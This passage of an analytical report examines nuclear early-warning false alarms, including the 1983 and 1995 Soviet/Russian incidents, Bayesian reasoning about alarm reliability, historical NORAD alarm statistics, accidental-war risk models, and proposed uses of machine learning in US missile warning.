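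Podvig's argument rests mainly on the fourth step. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet planners considered launch on warning and rejected it, choosing instead to absorb an attack and fire whatever survived. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so the planners could expect to have plenty left. Another reason was that the Soviet Union could not really rely on dual phenomenology, as Podvig explains in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019). Its radars were so close to home that by the time they could confirm a satellite's report, the leaders would have had too little time to decide before the first warheads landed. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to fire during an attack, but only after the first warheads had exploded.

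Western observers assumed otherwise, which explains much of the story's later fame. The Soviet Union had put many warheads on land-based missiles in silos, which an enemy could attack. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003), almost all Western analysts concluded that such missiles were for a first strike or for launch on warning. On that assumption, a satellite alarm could easily have led to a launch.

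Some evidence complicates Podvig's account. He accepts that the Soviet system was technically able to launch on warning, although at extreme risk. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book that he edited in 2001, describes the detection of missiles aimed at Russia as the basis for determining that an attack has begun. That is not quite the same as a basis for firing, but it gives early warning a larger role than his later work does. A false alarm alone would not have launched any missiles, but a preliminary command sent in error would still have brought the forces one step closer to firing. It would have authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if that post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

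Earlier Soviet errors suggest that the higher command posts were fairly good at rejecting false reports. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its main computer in training mode, without telling his superiors, to show a visiting party official how the system worked. The simulated Chinese missile attack reached every higher command post, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the system treated an American missile track kept for calibration as a real attack. Neither alarm set off the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s, a fault had sent about 30 missile-force command posts an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. Podvig believes that operators' low opinion of their equipment was a protection.

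His case is strong, but it rests on what the procedures required, not on records of the General Staff's discussions that night. Even without Petrov, his superiors would probably have recognised the alarm as false, and if they had not, they probably still would not have launched. Nobody knows, though, what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack. His report gave his superiors a reason to disbelieve the computer, and he could not have known whether they would have doubted it without him.

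### 25 January 1995: the rocket from Andøya

At 06:24 GMT on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was 21 metres long and weighed about six tonnes. It climbed north, away from Russia, to a height of roughly 1,500 kilometres. After 23 minutes it came down in the sea off Spitsbergen, as planned. Scientists had launched more than 600 rockets from the site before, but none as large.

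An early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, in north-western Russia, detected the scientists' rocket, a Black Brant. Forden and colleagues compared its flight with that of the Trident, the missile that American submarines carry, and found them remarkably similar. The Black Brant dropped its first two stages too low for the radar to detect. The third stage also burned out below the radar's horizon, but its momentum carried it up into view, where it followed the rocket at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage then climbed at a height and speed similar to those of a Trident burning its second stage. The rocket also shed its nosecone at about the point where a Trident would.

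The rocket was alone and flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. Military planners feared that an enemy might begin an attack by exploding warheads high above the Arctic to blind the radars before the main force arrived. A Trident missile with several warheads could do this from that position. Forden and colleagues call it a "near certainty" that the Russian radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm at such a track. They inferred this from the rocket's flight, because the Russian government has never released the official details.

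### How the notice failed to reach the radar crews

Norway had announced the launch in advance. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005) published the diplomatic note that Norway's foreign ministry sent to all embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994. In it, the ministry announced three rocket launches between 15 January and 10 February, between 5 a.m. and noon local time, and gave the areas where each stage would fall. The actual launch was within those hours. The ministry identified the large rocket as "one Black Brant XII which is a four stage configuration", but gave neither its size nor the height it would reach. According to *How Boris saved the Kremlin* (Higgins, 1995), Norway also sent an air-traffic notice and broadcast details by radio on the day.

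The note probably got as far as the Russian defence ministry. Yury Fokin, a senior Russian foreign ministry official, said in The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice* that his ministry forwarded it on 28 December and again on 30 December. The defence ministry declined to comment. Fokin was defending his own department, but he gave exact dates that the defence ministry could have denied.

Nobody has established what happened to the notice after that. Podvig thinks the radar operators most likely never received it. He also suggests that someone may have registered it without noticing how large this rocket was. The crews would then have expected another small research rocket, which would not have matched the track on their screens. In that case, future notices would need to be more detailed as well as faster. Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident, and governments have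 since negotiated wider launch notification agreements.

### Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase

The Russian president's briefcase, called Cheget, is a communications terminal that connects him with the military leadership and allows him to authorise the preliminary command. It has no button that fires missiles, although many retellings include one.

In the first public report of the incident, on the afternoon of the launch, the news agency Interfax wrongly announced that Russian defences had shot down a rocket from northern Europe. It withdrew the story within about an hour. Russia had no missile defences in the area. The next day President Boris Yeltsin told an Interfax journalist that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time. The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile* quotes him as adding that he had "linked up instantly" with the defence minister and his generals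 and had followed the rocket from beginning to end.

Boris Yeltsin certainly claimed to have used his nuclear briefcase during the 1995 alert, but there are good reasons to doubt that he did. He also said that the rocket was "not so big", although it was the largest the site had ever launched, and that his forces knew within a minute where it would land. Russia's war in Chechnya was going badly, and he presented the episode as proof that the army was not weak. Some Western military observers in Moscow suspected at the time that he had invented the briefcase story. The officers who ran the warning system also benefited from showing how useful it was, because a rival branch of the armed forces wanted control of it.

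Podvig has changed his mind about whether the 1995 alarm reached Yeltsin. In 2000 he and his co-authors wrote that Yeltsin was directly involved in judging the alarm. In PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, written ten years after the event, he wrote that the alarm had apparently gone all the way up the chain of command. By 2020 he considered it "highly unlikely" that the alarm had reached Yeltsin, and he found it plausible that officers had staged a demonstration of the nuclear briefcase for him the next day. The positive evidence for a staged demonstration is thin, since Podvig cites only a private message from the nuclear scholar Bruce Blair. His stronger argument is that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has supported Yeltsin's version.

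Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, gives a different account in a 1997 paper excerpted in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020). He wrote that the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically activated the system up to and including the briefcase, but that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews. If he is right, the briefcase may have received a signal without Yeltsin considering a launch.

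### How dangerous was the alert of 1995?

Scientific American (1997) described the 1995 alert as a "frightening incident" that showed the danger of keeping nuclear forces on high alert. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, Yeltsin and his commanders followed the flight on their terminals while the strategic forces received a signal to raise their readiness. The Russians recognised their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before they would have had to decide on a launch. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, later called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. In 2013 the arms-control writer Joseph Cirincione wrote that Yeltsin's senior officers had probably advised him to launch, though he prefaced this with "we believe".

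The eight-minute deadline probably comes from Forden and colleagues, who calculated that a Trident from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after a radar first detected it. The deadline applies only to a government that intends to fire before the warheads land, and Podvig's work on the Soviet procedure suggests that Russia did not intend to. The signal to the forces is also in doubt, because Sokov reports that the alert did not reach the launch crews.

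Russian officers maintained that the system had worked properly, because it detected an unexpected rocket and stopped the alarm at the right level. One officer at a warning station told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen and required no extraordinary action. When asked to rank the incident against others, Podvig gave it three out of ten. He sees no way a single missile could have led to a launch, because the most the leaders could have done was send the preliminary command, and no account suggests that they did.

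Forden and colleagues offer a less reassuring explanation for why the alert ended calmly. Russia's satellites were observing the American missile fields that morning and had detected no launches. An attack to blind the radars would have made little sense without more missiles to follow it. But the satellites could not reliably rule out an attack by submarines, which may be why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. On this account, the system worked only because Russia had enough satellites in orbit to provide evidence against the radar warning. By 2000 most of those satellites had failed or worn out, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the rest could cover the American fields for at most 17 hours a day.

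Both accounts fit what is certain about that morning: a real rocket resembled a missile, a notice sent weeks earlier did not prevent the alarm, and the Russian military identified the mistake before anyone took an irreversible step. The evidence for a near-launch is weak, but the failure to pass on the notice was still serious because it left the radar crews to identify the rocket from its track alone.

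Podvig's reassurance about both alarms depends on a procedure that Russia may not keep. The nuclear doctrine it published in 2020 allows it to use nuclear weapons after receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. A 2024 revision added a massive launch of other air and space weapons as grounds for nuclear use. Podvig notes that the wording may be meant only to make an attacker uncertain, and that the geography which discouraged launch on warning in Soviet times has not changed. He writes that false alarms would become more dangerous if Russia did adopt launch on warning in practice.

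## Why can an accurate detector still give mostly false alarms?

No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every report of one has been false. Faulty equipment and human error are only part of the reason. Real attacks are also so rare that a detector can judge almost every event correctly and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It starts from the prior, which is the probability before anyone saw the evidence. It then adjusts the prior according to how often such evidence appears when the event is real and how often it appears when the event is not. For a warning of attack, the formula is:

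P(attack | alarm) = [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack)] ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction covers alarms that a real attack sets off, and the bottom covers all alarms, real and false. The answer is the share of alarms that are real.

A hypothetical warning system judges 5,000 infrared events a year. It wrongly calls 1 harmless event in 10,000 an attack, and it catches 99 per cent of real attacks. The chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. These round numbers do not describe any actual equipment.

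This system would produce 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5 false alarms a year, or one every two years, and 0.99 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00099 real alarms a year. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore 0.00099 ÷ 0.50099, or about 0.2 per cent. Over 1,000 years, its operators would see about 500 false alarms and one real one.

Only about 0.2 per cent of the detector's alarms are real, even though it is right about 99.99 per cent of harmless events. The two figures are easy to confuse. Catching every attack instead of 99 per cent of them would barely change the share of alarms that are real. To make an alarm as likely to be real as false, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate about 500-fold, to 1 in 5 million harmless events.

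### The same alarm in a crisis

In a crisis, leaders might reasonably think an attack much more likely, say 1 in 10 a year. The same detector still gives a false alarm every two years, but the expected number of real alarms rises to 0.099 a year, so the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 17 per cent.

An alarm is equally strong evidence in peacetime and in the crisis. This detector is 9,900 times as likely to go off for an attack as for a harmless event, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900. In peacetime, the odds that any one event is an attack start at about 1 to 5 million, and an alarm raises them to about 1 to 500. In the crisis, the odds start a hundred times higher, and the same alarm raises them to about 1 to 5. Stanislav Petrov reasoned the same way in 1983 when he doubted an alarm partly because no crisis had led up to it.

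An alarm is even more likely to be real if leaders expect an attack soon. If they think there is a 1 in 10 chance of attack within the next month, and only about 0.04 false alarms are expected in that month, an alarm would be real about 70 per cent of the time.

The accuracy of these percentages depends on the prior, which is a human judgement. If leaders believe the chance of attack is 1 in 10 a year when it is really still 1 in 1,000, 99.8 per cent of alarms will still be false, but leaders will find them far more convincing. This is why false alarms are most dangerous in a crisis, even if the equipment works as well as ever.

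American procedure seems to have strengthened the effect. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment. A faulty sensor during a period of high tension could therefore convince NORAD that an attack was under way. In a nuclear crisis, NORAD could also count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

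Giving tension the same weight as a sensor is hard to justify. In the example, the crisis raised the odds of attack a hundredfold, while the detector's alarm raised them nearly ten-thousandfold. A real crisis may justify a larger increase, but treating it as equal to a satellite report is a strong assumption.

Tension may also bring more events for the system to judge. According to Hayes, an uneventful shift at the Buckley control station involves between six and 20 missiles, while the two sides in recent wars may fire hundreds in a day. If the error rate per event stays the same, more launches mean more false alarms. Many of these launches would be real missiles aimed at somebody else, which are harder to dismiss than sunlight on a cloud.

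### Choosing the detection threshold

Engineers show the effect of moving the detection threshold on a graph called a receiver operating characteristic curve. The horizontal axis is the share of harmless events that set off a false alarm, and the vertical axis is the share of real attacks the system catches.

The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the system reports nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs steeply, because the clearest attacks give a stronger signal than almost any harmless event. It then flattens, because the last few attacks look so ordinary that the system can catch them only by also reporting many harmless events. It ends in the top right corner, where the system reports everything. A detector that guessed at random would produce a straight diagonal line between these corners.

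The illustrative system operates at one point on such a curve. A looser setting might catch 99.9 per cent of attacks but give a false alarm for 1 in 1,000 harmless events, or five false alarms a year. A stricter setting might give a false alarm for only 1 in a million harmless events, or one every 200 years, but miss a tenth of attacks. With the peacetime prior, about 0.02 per cent of alarms would be real at the loose setting and about 15 per cent at the strict one.

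*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, treated the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms as unavoidable. It called a missed attack a Type I error and a false alarm a Type II error, the reverse of the usual labels. The trade-off is unavoidable for any single detector, but a better detector, whose ROC curve is closer to the top left corner, can reduce both errors at once.

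Whether a better detector reduces false alarms is a policy decision. A government could use it to catch the same share of attacks with fewer false alarms, or lower the threshold to catch fainter launches and end up with as many false alarms as before.

The right threshold for an alarm depends on what people do in response. Acting on an alarm makes sense if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm of ignoring a real attack, exceeds the chance that it is false, multiplied by the harm of acting on a false alarm. When only 0.2 per cent of alarms are real, ignoring a real attack has to be at least about 500 times as harmful as acting on a false alarm. Starting bombers' engines easily passes that test, which fits Harold Brown's 1980 view that any missile warning had to raise the bombers' alert.

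Launching missiles on a 0.2 per cent chance of a real attack fails the test, because launching in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war. In the crisis example, where the chance is 17 per cent, the required ratio falls from about 500 to about 5. Leaders who weighed the harms consistently would therefore act on weaker evidence in a crisis, and would act on false alarms more often.

### How often the American system raised alarms

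The best public figures on how many events American officers had to judge cover 1977 to 1983. Marsh took them from a February 1984 letter from Air Force Space Command. They are counts of the telephone conferences held at the first two of the warning system's three levels.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
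|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats. Six escalated to a threat assessment conference, and none concerned an attack. Including routine conferences, about 1 in 3,100 reached the higher level. The illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore not absurdly high or low for equipment of that period, though a conference is not the same as a detector's alarm.

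Hart and Goldwater give the same figures for 1979. For the first half of 1980 they report 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Every routine conference they counted followed either a real signal a sensor had picked up or a change to the sensors. Errors in computers and communications equipment were a separate problem, and NORAD kept no records of them before June 1980. Its spokesmen thought such errors might happen two or three times a year. The conference counts therefore probably leave out some of the faults that matter most to a study of false alarms.

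Not all six threat assessment conferences resulted from equipment failures. Marsh writes that in each case the sensor site's display showed no sign of a launch, but Hart and Goldwater's list contradicts her, because sensors detected a real object in October 1979 and real launches in March 1980.

Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold between 1977 and 1983, but this does not show that the system was getting worse. Marsh offers three explanations: NORAD had introduced more sensitive sensors that needed continued testing, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. Meanwhile, threat assessment conferences fell to zero, and NORAD had changed its practice there too. By 1985, according to Marsh, its commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site could not confirm the report. The figures suggest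 that NORAD sensibly set a low threshold for looking at an event and a higher one for alerting senior officers.

No comparable figures for later years are public. Barrett and colleagues write that NORAD has chosen not to release false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, and Hayes found no current equivalent of Marsh's table. One likely reason for withholding such figures is that they would help an adversary work out what the sensors detect and how the officers respond. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether newer equipment has reduced false alarms.

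### Estimating the chance of an accidental war

Several researchers have used the old conference counts to estimate how likely a false alarm is to start a nuclear war. Marsh considered a policy of launching on evidence from only one kind of sensor. She counted six threat assessment conferences in six years, although her table covers seven, and assumed a rate of one a year. If the president launched every time, an accidental war would occur after a year on average. She presents this as a lower bound, since a president might well wait or refuse. If launching also required confirmation from a second kind of sensor, her minimum would rise to about 19,467 years, provided the two sensors' errors are independent.

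Barrett and colleagues report that *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), by Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott, estimates the chance that a serious false alarm would remain unresolved during a crisis, when a leader might face great pressure to launch. It does not estimate how often crises happen, so its result is not a yearly risk of war.

The time available is central to this approach. In *Appendix and Supplement*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) take decision times from the 1986 study. For an American president in a crisis, the best guess was 20.25 minutes against land-based missiles and 3.25 minutes against missiles from submarines. They put the average time officers need to resolve an alarm at 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5.

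Barrett and colleagues assume that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, so officers are equally likely to settle a still-unresolved alarm in each successive minute. If they take y minutes on average and the leader has w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm outlasts the decision time is e^(−w/y). With an average of 3.5 minutes, an apparent attack by land-based missiles would remain unresolved in about 0.3 per cent of cases, and one by submarine missiles in about 40 per cent.

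At the 1983 rate of 255 conferences on possible threats a year, a 30-day crisis would include about 21. If all of them appeared to involve submarine missiles, about eight would last longer than the time available for a decision. If all appeared to involve land-based missiles, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that at least one would last that long.

These numbers depend heavily on treating each conference as a potential false alarm of attack. Marsh had already criticised an earlier study by Sennott and Crissey on this point. NORAD did not count routine displays as false alarms, because officers resolved them before anyone senior had to make a decision. Marsh also objected to the study's assumption that retaliation would be automatic once time ran out. Her criticism is fair, because a conference about a Soviet test missile clearly heading for the Pacific does not put a president under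 pressure to launch, and a model that counts it will overstate the danger.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a disaster. They assumed that false alarms arrive at random at the rates in Marsh's table and that the Russian system works much like the American one. They put the most likely chance of a crisis at 2 per cent a year, with a maximum of 6 per cent, and the length of a crisis at 13 to 30 days. In calm periods, leaders would need evidence from two kinds of sensor before launching, whereas in a crisis one unresolved alarm could be enough.

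Barrett and colleagues then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain number from a range. The average chance of a mistaken launch was 2 per cent a year and the median was 0.9 per cent, with 90 per cent of results between 0.02 and 7 per cent. When they assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm periods, the average fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

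About half of the average risk therefore comes from crises, although the model assumes that crises take up less than 0.2 per cent of the time. This fits the effect of a higher prior, but it also follows partly from the model's assumptions that leaders in a crisis have weaker evidence and are more willing to launch. The averages also imply that roughly a third of crises would end in a mistaken launch. That seems high, but the Cuban missile crisis, the main case behind the estimate, is too little evidence to refute it.

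The model's weakest number is the chance that a leader who receives a serious false alarm will launch. Nobody has done so, and Barrett and colleagues know of only one leader who may have considered it, Boris Yeltsin in 1995. So they used a standard statistical formula for events that have not yet happened. With one case and no launch, the formula gives an average launch probability of one in three. For false alarms during a crisis, they had no cases, so it gives one in two.

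If Podvig is right that the 1995 alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, the formula loses its only case for calm periods, and the estimated chance of launch in them rises from one in three to one in two, even though the history has become less alarming. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how little evidence there is and hardly at all on how leaders behave. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure, in which leaders waited for nuclear explosions before firing, also conflicts with the assumption that Russia would launch as the United States might.

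The historical record is only a weak check on the model. There was no mistaken launch in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, and Barrett and colleagues calculate that this rules out a risk above about 8 per cent a year with 95 per cent confidence. The record is consistent with any lower risk, including their whole range and a risk close to zero. They also compare their median with a similar estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman, who put the chance that deterrence would fail for any reason at about 1 per cent a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they took their crisis rate from Hellman.

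The model is more useful for comparing measures than for predicting war. In the model, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, because leaders would have longer to resolve an alarm. If each country covertly took its forces off alert half the time, the median would fall to 0.5 per cent. The ranking depends on the model's assumptions, but more time allows officers to resolve more alarms whatever the exact risk is.

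Halving the false alarm rate cuts the risk in the model by slightly less than half, because each past alarm that officers stopped counts as evidence that they will stop the next one. Fewer alarms provide less of that evidence, so the estimated chance that an alarm will reach the president is higher. Officers may well become less practised if alarms are rare, but the model does not include that effect.

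Governments do not seem to have a better estimate. RAND, an American research organisation, reported that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues had to assume that false-alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 still applied in 2013, so their results cannot show whether any newer detector has made war more or less likely.

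## What has been proposed for AI in missile warning, and what is in use?

Military officers and government advisers have proposed machine learning for almost every step of missile warning, but there is little public evidence of what the armed forces use. The firmest evidence concerns FORGE, software that has processed data from American warning satellites since September 2025.

### Automation before machine learning

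Computers have helped to run warning systems since the 1950s. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, begins the story with SAGE, an American air-defence network whose computers tracked aircraft by radar and guided interceptors towards them. The next radar network, which mistook the moon for a missile attack in 1960, used automatic processing to pick possible missiles out of cluttered echoes. By the 1970s American satellites were matching infrared signals to the signatures of missile exhaust. (Peter Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, wrote his paper for the Federation of American Scientists. He is not the Hayes who analysed Strategic Command's instruction.)

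When an earlier rule-based system made a mistake, an engineer could in principle find the faulty rule and change it, but correcting a trained model is much harder. Hays thinks the safest role for machine learning is also far harder to judge, because its speed and scope differ so much from those of earlier automation.

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on AI and defence. In the chapter of its 2021 final report titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission recommended that the United States publicly state that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A footnote to that recommendation adds that AI "should assist" with early warning, launch detection and sensor fusion to "validate single sensor detections and potentially eliminate false detections".

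The footnote cites no tests. The hope of eliminating false detections also conflicts with Strategic Command's 2011 statement that the potential for anomalous reports could never be eliminated.

### Five tasks for machine learning

Proposals for machine learning in missile warning cover five tasks.

| Task | What the software would do | Furthest stage on public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Remove sensor noise and events of no interest | Probably in use |
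| Classifying | Work out what kind of missile the sensors have detected | Experiments for missile defence |
| Predicting | Estimate where the missile will land | Conventional calculation in use; machine learning only discussed |
| Combining | Merge data from several sensors into one track or verdict | Under study |
| Summarising | Give commanders a short account of events and their options | In development |

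FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) is the Space Force's new ground system for its warning satellites. The 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted the data-processing software for operations on 23 September 2025. It improves the speed, accuracy and cyber-resilience of warning, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*.

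The clearest evidence that FORGE uses machine learning comes from SciTec, the company that developed it. Matt McHugh, a SciTec executive, said that FORGE delivers image processing, signal detection and "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning in all layers of the software (reported in Oxford, 2025). His description doesn't make clear what the trained models do. They might decide whether a bright spot is a launch, or they might only clean up the image before a conventional program decides. McHugh also has a product to promote, so his description is weaker evidence than a technical account from the Space Force would be.

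FORGE also handles data from the surviving Defense Support Program satellites, a type first launched in the 1970s. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, the programme's manager, told Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying organisation, that switching off any sensor would degrade current operations. Any trained model that uses all this data must therefore handle input from sensors of very different ages.

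The Space Force is also trying to reduce its operators' workload. Major Ana Clark leads its OPIR TAP Lab, which develops software for infrared warning data. She told Payload, a space-industry news outlet, that one goal is a "virtual operator" that would filter out low-priority events and leave the important ones to a person. If the Space Force built one, a person might never see an event that it wrongly discarded. The lab has also produced unclassified synthetic data (artificial recordings) so that companies without access to secret data can develop algorithms.

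The public evidence on using AI to classify missiles comes from missile defence. Hays writes that the Missile Defense Agency, which develops American interceptors, has experimented with algorithms that tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings, citing a Pentagon news story from August 2021. This work only partly overlaps with warning, because an interceptor crew must find the warhead among decoys and debris, while a warning officer must decide whether a launch is an attack.

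Predicting where a ballistic missile will land does not need machine learning. Once the engines stop, gravity and air resistance determine the missile's path, so a computer can calculate the impact point from measurements of position and speed. A hypersonic glide vehicle is harder to predict because, after a rocket carries it up, it glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can turn on the way. A model trained on recorded flights might learn which turns are likely, but this would help only if the enemy flew the weapon in war as it had in tests. L3Harris, which builds sensors for the new American satellites, advertises onboard processing that can follow hypersonic missiles, which is easier than forecasting their targets.

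Some senior U.S. commanders support sensor fusion. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, wants the military to combine satellite data with intelligence to detect threats better, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technology, partly because agencies keep their intelligence to themselves. In TWZ's *U.S. Must Fuse Missile Warning And Defense To Defeat Future Threats*, the deputy commander of U.S. Space Command argued that because one radar can track a satellite, detect a missile and later guide an interceptor, its data should go to one place from which each mission takes what it needs. This is a good argument for sharing data, which does not require machine learning.

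Hays writes that the U.S. military is already exploring AI to combine sensor data and to distinguish real threats from space debris and sunlight, which caused the false alarms over Oregon in 1979 and Montana in 1983. CJADC2, the Pentagon's wider project to link the sensors and weapons of all its services, relies on similar software. It is meant for conventional war, but Hays considers its tools directly relevant to nuclear command. Chinese researchers are also working on using machine learning to combine sensor data, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*.

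The fifth task, summarising for commanders, begins after the sensor data arrives. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, said that it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools", according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). A month later he said he wanted to give a president options in minutes rather than hours. He mentioned processing intelligence and checking the status of his forces as uses for AI. He also said that Strategic Command would never have a computer like the one that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

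Cotton went a little further in his annual posture statement to Congress in March 2025. Hays quotes him as seeing opportunities to adopt AI in "the nuclear systems architecture". Cotton also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise should cover warning, since warning informs the decision.

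Many official statements about AI in nuclear command are about tasks such as communications and maintenance, not sensors or warning. At a 2025 symposium that TWZ attended, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said that AI should choose the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict when equipment would need maintenance. Space Systems Command says that Space Force officials divide their AI tools into enterprise, functional and mission-specific kinds, ranging from the mundane to the critical. A general who says that the service is adopting AI may therefore mean a use unrelated to detecting missiles.

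### New satellites and missile defence

The American government is spending heavily on sensors that will produce far more data. L3Harris says its work includes the Missile Defense Agency's satellites for tracking hypersonic and ballistic missiles, and the first three batches of the Tracking Layer, a network of warning satellites that the Space Development Agency is buying. In May 2026 the Space Development Agency's director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, also took charge of the Space Force's other missile warning and tracking programmes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

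BAE Systems won a $151 million contract to develop command-and-control software for the ground-based FORGE system, according to *Space Force accelerates Missile Warning capabilities* (Oxford, 2025). The contract shows that the software has funding, but not that a trained model will decide what counts as a launch.

Golden Dome, the planned missile defence of the American homeland, would also depend on these satellites. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, warned in August 2026 that the project would be in serious trouble without the $350 billion the Pentagon requested in a special budget bill. AI for the interceptors is also some way off. According to Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit*, published in July 2026, the company's Next Generation Interceptor "aims to adopt" continuous learning from flight and sensor data.

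Merging missile defence with warning could itself affect false alarms. A defence crew has to fire within minutes or lose its chance, so it has good reason to accept a lower detection threshold. Warning of an attack on the homeland is supposed to be unambiguous, which favours a higher one. If both missions use the same processed data, whoever sets the threshold will have to serve both.

### The case for using AI

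Supporters of AI in missile warning point first to the volume of data. Clark expects many more sensors in orbit over the next ten years. General B. Chance Saltzman, as head of the Space Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that "our analysts are overwhelmed". He was speaking about tracking objects in space, but warning crews face a similar problem during a regional war. David Miller, a Space Force general, said in the same article that automation and data fusion were "the only way to get this done". He warned that without them, an operator with too much data "picks their favorite" sensor and neglects the others.

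Miller's warning is serious, because an operator who relies on one favourite sensor gives up the main protection against a false alarm. But crews can also cope with more missiles in ways that don't depend on better software. Iran attacked Israel with missiles in April and October 2024, and a Space Force commander said that his crews were "much faster" the second time. He credited better tactics and procedures, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force, Air Force leaders discuss Missile Defense Strategy*. Miller credited a unit structure that put space operators and intelligence staff together.

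Supporters also point to targets that are harder to track. Sandhoo says in Space4Peace's *Countering missile threats 'left of launch'* that the threat will get "faster and dimmer". A glide vehicle flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so a ground radar detects it later. After its rocket burns out, it gives off much less heat than the exhaust did, so a satellite needs a more sensitive detector to follow it, and that detector also picks up more clutter. The strongest technical reason for trying machine learning is that a model might separate faint missiles from clutter better than the present software does.

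The last argument is that AI would give leaders more time. Hays writes that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so leave time for longer conferences among more people. As a rough estimate based on the model that Barrett and colleagues used, if AI cut the average time to resolve an alarm from 3.5 minutes to 2, the share of apparent submarine attacks still unresolved at the leader's deadline would fall from about 40 to about 20 per cent.

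This benefit has a physical limit, because faster software cannot bring a missile above a radar's horizon any sooner. It also depends on how leaders use the time saved. If they come to expect an answer within two minutes, they may use the extra minutes to prepare a response sooner rather than to check the alarm.

### The case for caution

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, led Project Maven, the Pentagon's 2017 programme for analysing surveillance data with machine learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he lists better early warning as one way AI might make nuclear war less likely. But he thinks the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in launching weapons, probably outweigh the benefits.

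Shanahan worries most about AI's indirect influence. A model in an intelligence system or a conventional sensor might make a small error that passes into other systems and grows. The officers advising the president might not know that AI had shaped their view of events, and in a crisis they would have no time to find out. He says no current simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system under the strain of a real crisis, so exercises are necessary but not enough. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

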